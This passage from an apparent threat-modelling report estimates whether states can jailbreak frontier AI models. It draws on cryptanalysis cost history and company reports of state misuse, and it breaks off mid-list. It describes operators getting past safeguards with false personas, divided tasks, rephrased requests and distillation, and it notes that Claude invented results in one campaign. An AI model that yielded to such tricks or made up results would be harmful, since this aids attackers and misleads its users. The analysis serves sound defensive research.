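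Most of the work of solving the problem depends only on the prime, and millions of servers shared the same few primes. A state could therefore do one huge calculation for a popular prime and afterwards read any connection that used it. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in an updated *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, estimated the cost as follows:

1. They solved the problem for 512-bit primes. The initial calculation took a week per prime, mostly on borrowed university computers, and breaking each connection then took about 70 seconds.
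2. In 2015 they had predicted that a 768-bit prime would take 37,000 core-years, meaning the work of 37,000 processor cores for a year. Another team did it in 2016 with about 5,000.
3. They scaled this result up to 1,024 bits, using a formula for how the work grows. The answer was 1,220 times as much work, or about 6 million core-years.
4. They converted the work into money. Special-purpose chips for one stage would cost about $8 million and hardware for the other about $5 million, so $13 million would buy equipment that can process one prime per year.
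5. They compared this with the $10.5 billion that the US government budgeted for codebreaking in 2012.

The formula describes the number field sieve, the best published method. For a number N, the work grows roughly in proportion to:

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The numbers were far from exact. The 768-bit prediction was more than seven times too high, mainly because software and methods improved. The cost estimate for 1,024 bits fell from "hundreds of millions of dollars" in 2015 to $13 million in 2019. Adrian and colleagues warned that estimates from the formula alone are often wrong by a factor of ten. But ten times $13 million is still little more than 1% of the budget, and the low hundreds of millions are only a few percent. None of these errors would have changed the team's conclusion that a state could plausibly afford the attack.

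The possible gain was also large. Adrian and colleagues calculated that, after processing a single 1,024-bit prime, a state could passively read traffic to about two thirds of the virtual private networks (VPNs) they scanned and to about a quarter of the servers that administrators log in to remotely.

### Whether the NSA was doing it

A state that can afford an attack has not necessarily carried it out. Documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA showed that the agency could decrypt VPN traffic, but not what mathematics it used. Adrian and colleagues examined rival explanations, much as the CIA's Richards Heuer recommended in his method, the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst using this method lists all the plausible explanations, checks every piece of evidence against each of them, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for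 it.

| Evidence | The NSA solved Diffie-Hellman | The NSA infected routers | The VPN protocol had an unknown flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process needed both sides of the opening exchange | Fits | Fits badly, because a known NSA router implant did not need them | Could fit |
| High-performance computers helped recover the key | Fits | Fits badly | Could fit |
| The process worked on many VPNs, whoever owned them | Fits | Fits badly, because someone must infect each router | Fits |
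| Researchers had studied the protocol closely and found no such flaw | Fits | Fits | Fits badly |
| The codebreaking budget was growing | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The last row doesn't help choose between the explanations, since a growing budget fits all of them. An analyst who began with the first explanation and looked only for support might have counted it as confirmation. The other rows favour the explanation that the NSA broke Diffie-Hellman, although Adrian and colleagues acknowledged that the agency could have used other means, and it has never confirmed the break. "Probable", with moderate confidence, seems a fair description.

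In a 2018 experiment, David Mandel and colleagues found that training intelligence analysts in Heuer's method did not improve their probability judgements, but averaging several analysts' answers did. The table is still useful to a company as a record that colleagues can challenge.

According to Freedom to Tinker (2015), a technology policy blog, the NSA had given outsiders a hint by recommending a switch to elliptic curve cryptography, which has no known weakness of this kind. Many people ignored the advice because the NSA gave no detailed reasons and had apparently tried to plant weaknesses in other standards. As with DES, they could not tell whether the agency was protecting them or deceiving them.

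### The factoring record of September 2026

RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number, which means finding the two primes that multiply to make it. The same formula describes how the work grows. In December 2009 a team factored a 768-bit number. The team extrapolated from earlier records of 512 bits in 1999 and 663 bits in 2005, and expected 1,024-bit keys to become similarly vulnerable within a decade, according to ScienceBlog's *New record in the area of prime number decomposition*.

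The factoring record had grown by about 26 bits a year, a rate that would have brought it to 1,024 bits in 2019. In February 2020 it was only 829 bits, and it stayed there for more than six years. It was then broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on September 3, 2026, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026). In *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), Stephen Weis of Anthropic announced that he had factored an 896-bit number on September 19 with the help of Claude. He used idle graphics processors, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

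The formula shows how much work each step required:

| Length of the number | First public factorisation | Work, relative to 829 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 768 bits | December 2009 | 0.16 |
| 829 bits | February 2020 | 1 |
| 862 bits | September 3, 2026 | 2.6 |
| 896 bits | September 19, 2026 | 6.7 |
| 1,024 bits | None | 200 |
| 2,048 bits | None | 230 billion |

The 896-bit factorisation needed only about seven times the work of the 2020 record, and computers had improved a great deal in between. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the record, attributes the progress to faster engineering, not new mathematics. Few people had much reason to attempt the next record, because the 2020 one had taken roughly 2,700 core-years and, as Scientific American noted, the contest that once paid prizes for factoring these numbers had ended long before. AI agents reduced the human effort of adapting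 the software.

The public record therefore depends on when someone last made the effort, and a state with large computers may have been able to do the same years earlier. Anyone using the record to estimate state ability would have kept the estimate at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. The formula and a budget would have given a much higher estimate throughout that period.

Factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. If the 896-bit factorisation costs $400,000 in rented computing time, the 1,024-bit one would cost about $12 million, slightly more than the whole budget of an OC4 operation. If that estimate is off by a factor of ten either way, the cost is between $1.2 million and $120 million, which a major state can afford for a valuable key. In *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, written before the second September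 record, McPherrin (2026) already considered such an attack possible for a government.

Websites stopped using 1,024-bit RSA keys over a decade ago, according to McPherrin, but anyone who still relies on one in older equipment should assume that a well-funded state can break it. This method does not pose the same danger to today's standard 2,048-bit keys. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that breaking one would take about 35 billion times the work of the September record. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, estimated roughly 10 billion times the work of factoring Lu's smaller number. The two estimates differ by several times, but both describe far more computing than anyone could pay for.

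The formula gives the cost of only one method. In September, researchers forged signatures under 1,024-bit RSA without factoring the key (TechSpot, *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*, 2026). *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the attack as within the reach of states, though not yet very practical. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the cost of such forgeries and found a cheaper way to factor the keys (Kovacs, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, 2026). A state with a better secret method would pay even less. The formula therefore gives a lower bound on what a state can break with a given budget, just as a published jailbreak gives a lower bound on what a state knows.

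### Why jailbreaks have no such formula

The formula works because numbers of the same length are about equally hard to factor if their primes are properly chosen, and the numbers don't change during the attack. Once the software exists, the search needs few new ideas, so a state can buy more processors and know roughly what it will achieve with them.

AI models have no equivalent of key length, which helps analysts estimate the effort needed to break a cipher. General capability is a poor guide to how well a model resists jailbreaks, and nobody has found another measure that predicts how much effort the next model will take to break. The few published figures for expert hours don't establish a general rule. The defender can also change the safeguards while attackers are searching for a jailbreak, and extra people help only if they have the necessary skill.

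Regular patterns do exist on a smaller scale. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), John Hughes and colleagues tested an automated attack that makes many attempts. Its success rate rose so smoothly with the number of attempts that they could predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. A state could use such a curve to estimate how many attempts it would need against one fixed model. But it would have to measure a new curve for every model, and a new classifier could immediately make an existing curve useless.

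Claims about jailbreaks are also harder to check than claims about factoring. Lu at first revealed almost nothing about how he had factored the 862-bit number, but anyone could check the result by multiplying the two primes he had published. Checking a jailbreak claim requires a working prompt, access to the right version of the model and someone who can judge the answer.

A company can still copy the way Adrian and colleagues tested their reasoning. It could run a 10-hour red-team test, predict how many jailbreaks a 100-hour test would find, then run that test on the same version of the model. If its predictions in such tests are usually right to within a factor of three, it has some basis for a forecast about 1,000 hours. It would have much less basis for a forecast about a state's 40,000 hours, so it should ask whether its decision would change if that forecast were wrong by a factor of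 ten. The company doesn't need a more accurate forecast if a safeguard is worth buying whether the state has two secret jailbreaks or twenty.

### Which cases become famous

People remember GCHQ, DES and Flame because an intelligence agency turned out to be ahead in each case. Agencies seldom declassify searches that found nothing, and few readers would care if they did. Suppose states are ahead in only one field out of ten, and the public eventually hears about half of those fields but only one in a hundred of the others. Then about 85% of the cases the public knows would involve a state that was ahead, and someone who knew only those cases would greatly overestimate how common such leads are.

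The NSA also made mistakes in its own designs. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device designed by the NSA to let officials listen in. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the listening feature. In 1995 the NSA corrected a flaw in its own fingerprinting standard without explaining the flaw. Two cryptographers at a French defence ministry laboratory published an attack on the original version in 1998, which put the agency three years ahead of the public.

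The famous estimates are just as unrepresentative. The missile gap helped shape an election and the Iraq estimate helped justify a war, while a correct estimate usually causes no scandal. These cases show what mistakes look like, but not how often analysts make them or whether estimates are more often too high than too low. They are therefore not a good reason for a company to add a fixed margin to its own estimate.

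Slow disclosure biases the record in the other direction. GCHQ revealed Ellis's discovery 27 years after he made it, so many of the leads that secret services have gained since 2000 may still be secret. If a service discovered a new jailbreak technique in 2026 and waited as long to reveal it, the public would learn of it in 2053.

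## Comparing the estimate with what state operators have been caught doing

Intelligence services may hide a discovery for decades, but AI companies now publish accounts of state misuse of their models within months of catching it. A company can compare its estimate of what states can do with these accounts. If it believes several states have universal jailbreaks for its models, but investigators keep catching operators who use only simple tricks, either the estimate is too high or the operators don't need their best methods.

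### Two espionage campaigns

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group"). The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

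The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source hacking tools and wrote its own code mainly to connect them to Claude. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. The sustained activity eventually led to the group's detection.

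In September 2026, Anthropic described a campaign by GTG-20006, a group it links to Russia. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly ministries, defence bodies, embassies and defence companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took mail from at least eight organisations, development software for a drone's vision system, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* said the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. But Anthropic's count includes planning and reconnaissance as well as live attacks, so some targets may have lost nothing.

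Unlike GTG-1002, this group had its own malware. When a security product detected the malware, AI agents rewrote it until it got past the product. People stepped in mainly to adjust the automated workflows.

### How strong the attributions are

Anthropic's 2025 report attributes the attacks to the Chinese state without giving the evidence. It also lists no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other investigators could look for in their own records. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of indicators and added that existing defences would probably detect the attackers' open-source tools. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he did not believe that attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic may have withheld evidence to protect its detection methods, but without it outsiders cannot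 check the attribution.

The case against Russia is easier to examine. One of GTG-20006's operators speaks Russian, and the group's targets and methods fit Russian state espionage. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the American and British governments place in Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic also published indicators. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch, which reached travellers through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft's account supports Anthropic's description of the method, though a method alone doesn't identify who used it. Consistency with the public reporting isn't proof either, since a group can copy another's habits.

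A company should therefore put more weight on the Russian attribution than on the Chinese one. The difference matters less for estimating jailbreaking skill than for diplomacy, because both campaigns show what some capable group did with the models of the time.

### Other state use

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that groups linked to China and North Korea were using AI to look for software flaws. One North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. By September, Google was warning that AI gave attackers with few resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*).

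Two months later, Google announced that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out the first fully automated AI cyberattack. The tools were faster but less stealthy, leaving easily noticed traces (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The hackers' language does not show that they worked for the Russian state.

OpenAI's recent public cases are mostly about propaganda. In June 2026 it banned two sets of accounts that probably came from China. One set had been producing comments that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, according to *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian campaign. According to Antoniuk (2026), *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*,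 the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and much of what it published was original research by local staff who apparently did not know whom they worked for.

A year earlier, IT Brew (2025) had reported that OpenAI saw no evidence of attackers getting novel offensive capabilities from its models. Anthropic's September 2026 report is compatible with this in one respect, since the company found that none of the hacking operations depended on a technique new to defenders. AI had, however, made the familiar techniques much faster and cheaper.

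### How much skill at jailbreaking the cases show

The operators in these cases mostly lied about who they were or what the work was for, and split the work into parts that looked harmless. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls the false expert persona "a simple form of prompt injection". It also judged that in early 2026 threat actors had made no breakthroughs in bypassing the core security of frontier models.

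Simple methods often got past safeguards. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but that its safeguards were less effective when the developer split the work into smaller sessions. In another case, Claude refused to write a report for a user linked to Chinese police, but when the user asked in a different way, it named ten private citizens for the police to "control". Neither user needed anything like the universal jailbreaks that professional red-teamers develop.

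In Anthropic's report, the most methodical search for a way around a safeguard came from an AI developer trying to copy Claude. Anthropic hides part of Claude's reasoning so that competitors cannot train their own models on it. The developer sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting at the hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the developer then used the successful ones on a large scale. The developer was a company, and this safeguard protects a trade secret rather than dangerous knowledge. But people who can run such a search could run one against other safeguards, and a state could hire them.

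Operators tend to use the simplest method that works, so the methods investigators see are a lower bound on what operators can do. An officer who gets an answer by posing as a security tester has no reason to risk exposing a secret jailbreak. The more often an intelligence service with a better method would still choose the simple one, the less such a case should lower the estimate.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that an intelligence service has a private universal jailbreak. Suppose also that the service would use simple tricks in 80% of its operations if it had the jailbreak, and in all of them if it didn't. Catching one operation that used simple tricks would then lower the company's estimate only to 44%. Catching five would lower it to 25% if the service chose its method independently each time. If the service has a policy of saving its jailbreak, the last four would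 lower the estimate almost no further.

### Which operations the companies see

Companies can report only what they detect, and skilled operators are harder to detect. Suppose states run 20 crude operations and 20 skilled ones on a company's service, and the company catches half of the crude ones and 5% of the skilled ones. It will catch ten crude operations and one skilled one. Someone who read about all eleven would conclude that 91% of state operations are crude, when the true figure is 50%.

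Some detections also depend on luck or outside help. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. In a biological case, a platform serving virologists hid its requests by using an arrangement under which the provider keeps no data.

Each company also sees only part of what an operator does. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only how GTG-1002 used Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that threat actors increasingly seemed to use several models. An operator could take the harmless parts of a project to a well-protected model and the harmful parts to a less protected one, and neither company would see a jailbreak.

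Finally, companies choose which cases to publish, so a method's share of published cases is weak evidence of how common it is. Companies also have their own reasons for publishing. A report of a foiled foreign spy makes a company look vigilant, and a report about Chinese competitors copying its models supports its case for stricter rules.

The results of a fixed search would be more informative than a selection of cases. In one example from biology, Anthropic reports finding roughly 35 separate research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. If companies published the same kind of count for hacking, with the search rule and the number of false alarms, outsiders could compare one quarter with the next.

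### The missing Fable and Mythos cases

Only one case in Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, involved Fable or Mythos models, and it was a case of illicit copying. Anthropic also says more broadly that it found no malicious hacking activity on either. This is evidence, though weaker than it first appears, that states were not using those models heavily.

Fable 5 was on general sale for only about 65 of those 274 days, and Mythos 5 was never on general sale. An operation that began on Fable 5 in August might not yet have been detected when Anthropic wrote its report.

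The conclusion also depends on how likely Anthropic was to notice misuse. Suppose an analyst thought it 50% likely that some state had misused Fable by the end of August. If Anthropic had a 60% chance of noticing, its failure to find anything lowers that probability to 29%, but if it had a 10% chance, the probability falls only to 47%. The chance of noticing a campaign like GTG-1002's, with thousands of requests at several per second, would probably be near 60%. It would be nearer 10% for a few dozen careful questions from an ordinary-looking account, especially if the jailbreak also got past the classifiers that would normally flag them. Anthropic keeps Fable data for 30 days, so investigators who became suspicious in late August might have found the requests from early July already deleted.

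The White House reportedly suspected in June that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If the group did get access, Anthropic's monitoring missed the kind of case the estimate is about.

Anthropic has better evidence about Fable than the absence of cases. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), a Chinese developer, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up when the safeguards degraded its results. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A foreign researcher was planning work on dangerous bird flu strains, and Anthropic's classifiers limited the researcher to two of the company's weakest models. In both cases the safeguards reduced what a determined user got from the strongest model.

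Zhipu switched to an easier option, so its retreat does not show whether it could have broken Fable with more effort. As long as easier options exist, a company will see few attacks on its best-protected model, regardless of what states are able to do.

### Sophistication and attribution

Anthropic now considers an operation's sophistication an unreliable sign that a state was behind it, although investigators have traditionally relied on it. A French-speaking hacktivist working alone got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, using methods similar to those of the Russian espionage group. A Chinese-speaking team that found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month included two undergraduates.

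The effect on an investigation can be large. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% probability that a state is behind a campaign, then takes the campaign's quality into account. If states used to be ten times as likely as anyone else to run a campaign of that quality, the probability would have risen to 71%. If they are now only twice as likely, it rises to 33%.

Anthropic does not apply this consistently. In the same report, it concluded from the breadth and sophistication of the work that a China-based collector of information on directed-energy weapons used "state-grade tradecraft". A year earlier, it had called GTG-1002 highly sophisticated and well resourced. If Anthropic relied heavily on such impressions when it attributed GTG-1002 to China, that attribution is weaker now than it seemed in 2025.

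AI companies can read what operators write to the model, which gives them evidence that other investigators lack. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user mentioned being an information security officer for the Chinese state. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on secret propaganda operations. Such admissions can be better evidence of who someone works for than the quality of their code, though a careful operator will not make them.

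The account behind a request can also point to the wrong party. When hackers use a stolen access key, the activity appears to come from the key's owner. Anthropic also found that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them. One of those customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a targeted person and thought it was using Moonshot's own model. Anthropic could have counted this as the Chinese military misusing Claude, although the customer had neither chosen Claude nor jailbroken it.

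A company should not infer an attacker's capacity level from the quality of an attack, because an operation that looks like the work of a hundred people may have been run by two. An unreported universal jailbreak for a well-protected model would still suggest unusual skill until someone leaks or sells it.

### Whether a state needs a jailbreak

In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help, so the refusal made little difference to what the state did. OpenAI found matching posts online, though hardly anyone had viewed them.

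**Open-weight models.** The user's reports mentioned teams experimenting with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, on their own machines, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The evidence is firmer for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to build the service a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant stopped further development but not the surveillance. A state doesn't need to jailbreak such models because it can retrain them.

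**Home-grown models.** A state with its own AI industry can also ask a domestic developer for a model without safeguards. Few states have developers that can build a good one, and those that do still seem to want American models for some tasks. A Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report used a private model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. The private model presumably wasn't good enough for everything, or the researcher would not have risked using an American service.

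Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Since February 2026, Anthropic has accused seven Chinese developers of doing this covertly. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Distillation can get round a model's safeguards without breaking them, because the questions need not be dangerous, and the copy does not inherit those safeguards. In Anthropic's own research, copying a frontier model's general reasoning helped a weaker model towards dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even when few of the exchanges concerned those subjects.

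Zhipu collected answers to hacking exercises before it released GLM-5.3, which later outscored Fable 5 on a test of finding known software flaws. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much the copying contributed. Anthropic competes with all these developers, and its numbers come from its own logs. According to CyberScoop, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, made a similar accusation in the same week. Neither accusation shows that the Chinese government ordered the copying, but its services can use the resulting models.

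**Stolen and disposable accounts.** A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group found Chinese-linked groups pooling accounts from several AI companies and testing software that registers new accounts automatically. Someone using an ordinary stolen account still needs a jailbreak for anything the usual safeguards block, but an account stolen from a trusted-access programme may not have those safeguards. Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

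**Theft of weights.** A state that stole a frontier model's weights could remove its refusals and use it unobserved for as long as it liked. No other route offers the strongest model without any safeguards. Theft is also the hardest of these routes, and RAND's security levels describe the defences against it.

The distillation cases also suggest that a state could find the roughly 4,000 accounts that a 40,000-hour search might use up. One of Alibaba's two pools of accounts held nearly 5,000, and when Anthropic banned it, the traffic quickly moved to the other. At its peak, the operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, about 15 times as many as all the attempts in Anthropic's January test of its classifiers. Requests about weapons would attract more attention than requests for computer code, so a jailbreak search could not simply copy this operation. Still, a company should not assume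 that a shortage of accounts would stop a well-funded state.

### What a state gains

If other routes are open, a jailbreak matters only for what it adds to them. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a gate as the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder as the expertise, money, materials and access the actor can use to reach it. A state already has many rungs of its ladder, and a model increases the danger if it supplies a missing one.

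A leading cyber service is more likely to be short of labour than knowledge. It already has people who can break into a ministry, but not enough of them to break into every ministry it would like to. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work in GTG-1002's campaign, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, though time spent checking for results that Claude made up would reduce that gain. Anthropic describes a similar saving at a Chinese office that monitors religious groups, which uses an AI assistant to do work that once took many teams of analysts.

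A test that measures only whether a model provides knowledge that experts lack would miss this kind of uplift. A jailbreak that scores low for capability gain, because experts could already do everything it unlocks, might still be valuable to a service that is short of experts. But it would have to keep working through long tasks and be less trouble than running an open-weight model.

Weaker states may gain more from AI than stronger ones. Mali's service got a national surveillance system from one consultant with a Claude subscription, while a large intelligence agency could have built one with its own engineers. An estimate for states in general therefore hides a large difference between them, because the services most able to find a universal jailbreak may also have the least need for one.

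In biology, many of the missing steps are physical. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol as people with only the internet. But in a trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the laboratory work. A state institute already has the trained staff, materials and equipment that those participants lacked, so advice that wouldn't get a novice to a finished product could still help the institute. Trials with novices can't measure how much it would help.

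### What would confirm or contradict an estimate

An estimate is useful only if some finding could prove it wrong. A company should write down in advance which findings would make it raise or lower its figures, so that it can't later dismiss those findings as deception or luck. The table is based on an estimate that some states could find universal jailbreaks for the best-protected models and may already hold a few.

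| Finding | Effect on the estimate | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State operators use a universal jailbreak that no tester had reported | Confirms private ability and suggests a larger hidden stock | No known public case |
| Old logs show a state using a jailbreak months before anyone published it | Confirms a lead and measures its length | No known public case |
| State operators succeed with false identities and divided tasks | Changes little, because skilled and unskilled services would both do this | Common in company reports |
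| A well-resourced group gives up on a protected model and uses a weaker one | Supports the safeguards, but lowers the estimate of ability only slightly | Zhipu gave up on Fable |
| State operators keep attacking a protected model for months, with no alternative, and fail | Contradicts a high estimate of ability | No known public case |
| Bans keep a state off a service for months | Contradicts the assumption that states can always get accounts | A biology platform was back within days, and Alibaba switched account pools |
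| States do the same work equally well on their own models | Leaves the estimate of ability alone, but makes jailbreaks matter less | Partial evidence from China and Mali |
| A defector or leaked document describes a state's jailbreaking team, its size and its results | Could confirm or overturn the whole estimate | No known public case |

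## Revising a company's threat model

After a company has estimated what states can do and checked the estimate against known cases, it has to decide which attackers its safeguards must stop. The leading developers have published policies on this. Anthropic's is the most explicit about states, but even that policy includes no method for revising the company's view of them when someone reports a new jailbreak.

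### How Anthropic's policy treats states

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The first version set out the protections the company would need at each level of model capability. Anthropic would pause if it could not put those protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

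Two 2025 amendments to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dealt with states. In March, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against model theft. The standard had never covered highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment also excluded all other state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders in general.

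Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them one. It added that only a few employees might be capable of stealing a model. This is a reasonable argument about that risk, but accepting it makes the company more dependent on its jailbreak defences, and so on its estimate of who can beat them. The argument also does not address a state that wants the model for its own use, which would need only one compromised employee to steal it. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for the first time in the same month, so a sceptic might suspect that it dropped a requirement it could not meet.

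In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. It explained that making models highly robust against misuse by state-level actors would probably be difficult or impossible for one company (Anthropic, 2026). It had hoped governments would be helping by the time this mattered, but they had moved slowly. Version 3.0 therefore separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

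Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2. Three of its thresholds specify which attackers the industry's safeguards should stop:

| What the model can do | Attackers the industry should stop | What Anthropic itself plans |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
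| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Extend those protections to more uses, and brief policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as AI | Any team of users, including one backed by a top-tier state, and insiders with the highest access | Research unconventional security measures, monitor all internal AI development, and improve its own red-teaming |

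For the two higher thresholds, Anthropic recommends that even well-staffed attackers be unlikely to "reliably jailbreak" a model. A model would still meet this standard if an intelligence service occasionally got a forbidden answer from it, but not if the service had a jailbreak that lasted through a long operation.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 financial filing in which Anthropic announced that it had met the top threshold, which covers automated AI research. The company based this on what it expects from future models and did not consider that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had met it. Under Anthropic's own recommendation, the industry should now be able to argue that its safeguards would hold against top-tier states, though Anthropic has not promised to achieve this by itself.

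Anthropic has tried to make its red team more like a state's. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February, of finding at least as many serious jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic thought this might eventually keep it ahead of state-sponsored teams. It recorded the goal as complete on October 6, after comparing an automated red-teaming system with bounties that ran from April to September. Beating several hundred outsiders is a demanding test, but a state could also build an automated system, and the comparison covered only biological weapons.

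### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI starts from what a model can do instead of who might attack. Its *Preparedness Framework* prohibits releasing a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a "Critical" model, it also requires safeguards during development. When OpenAI labeled GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, it said a model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

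OpenAI wants Astra's safeguards to stop "malicious actors", so it doesn't have to decide which of them are states. But it still has to assume how much effort they will make, because a safeguard that withstands a criminal for a week may fail against a state that keeps trying for a year. OpenAI's safety framework is also about to change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI no longer considered the framework suited to the systems it was building.

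Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and matches them to security levels from RAND. In the September 2025 version, Google aimed for roughly level 2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats threat modelling for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse separately from whether the model has reached a critical level. This separation is useful because a new jailbreak can change the threat without changing what the model can do.

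### RAND's five security levels

RAND matched each of its security levels (SL) to one of the five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5:

| Level | Attacks it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by individual professionals (OC2) |
| SL3 | Operations by criminal groups, and insiders (OC3) |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers (OC4) |
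| SL5 | Those powers' top-priority operations (OC5) |

The lower levels are largely good ordinary practice, such as strong logins and limits on who can access the weights. The upper levels involve measures that few businesses have ever needed, such as a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights fill a terabyte and the machines can send out only a gigabyte a day, a thief needs more than two and a half years to copy them.

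Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for its two upper thresholds in the table above. EconoTimes reported that reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI no higher than level three. If those reviews used RAND's scale, both companies fall short of what Anthropic recommends for the models it expects to build.

RAND thought SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A company cannot check job applicants against an intelligence agency's files, and it may not know which of its suppliers a foreign service has infiltrated. In October, OpenAI asked governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). Such a requirement would at least stop a competitor from gaining an advantage by neglecting security.

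A company's threat model needs separate entries for theft and for jailbreaks. SL5 covers only theft, so a company could reach it and still release a model that a state can jailbreak through an ordinary account.

### Updating the estimate

Suppose four outside testers privately tell a company that they have found a universal jailbreak for its newest model. The company wants to know whether a particular intelligence service already had one. It can work this out in four steps:

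1. **Write down the prior estimate.** Before reading the details, the company records how likely it thought this was, say 50%.
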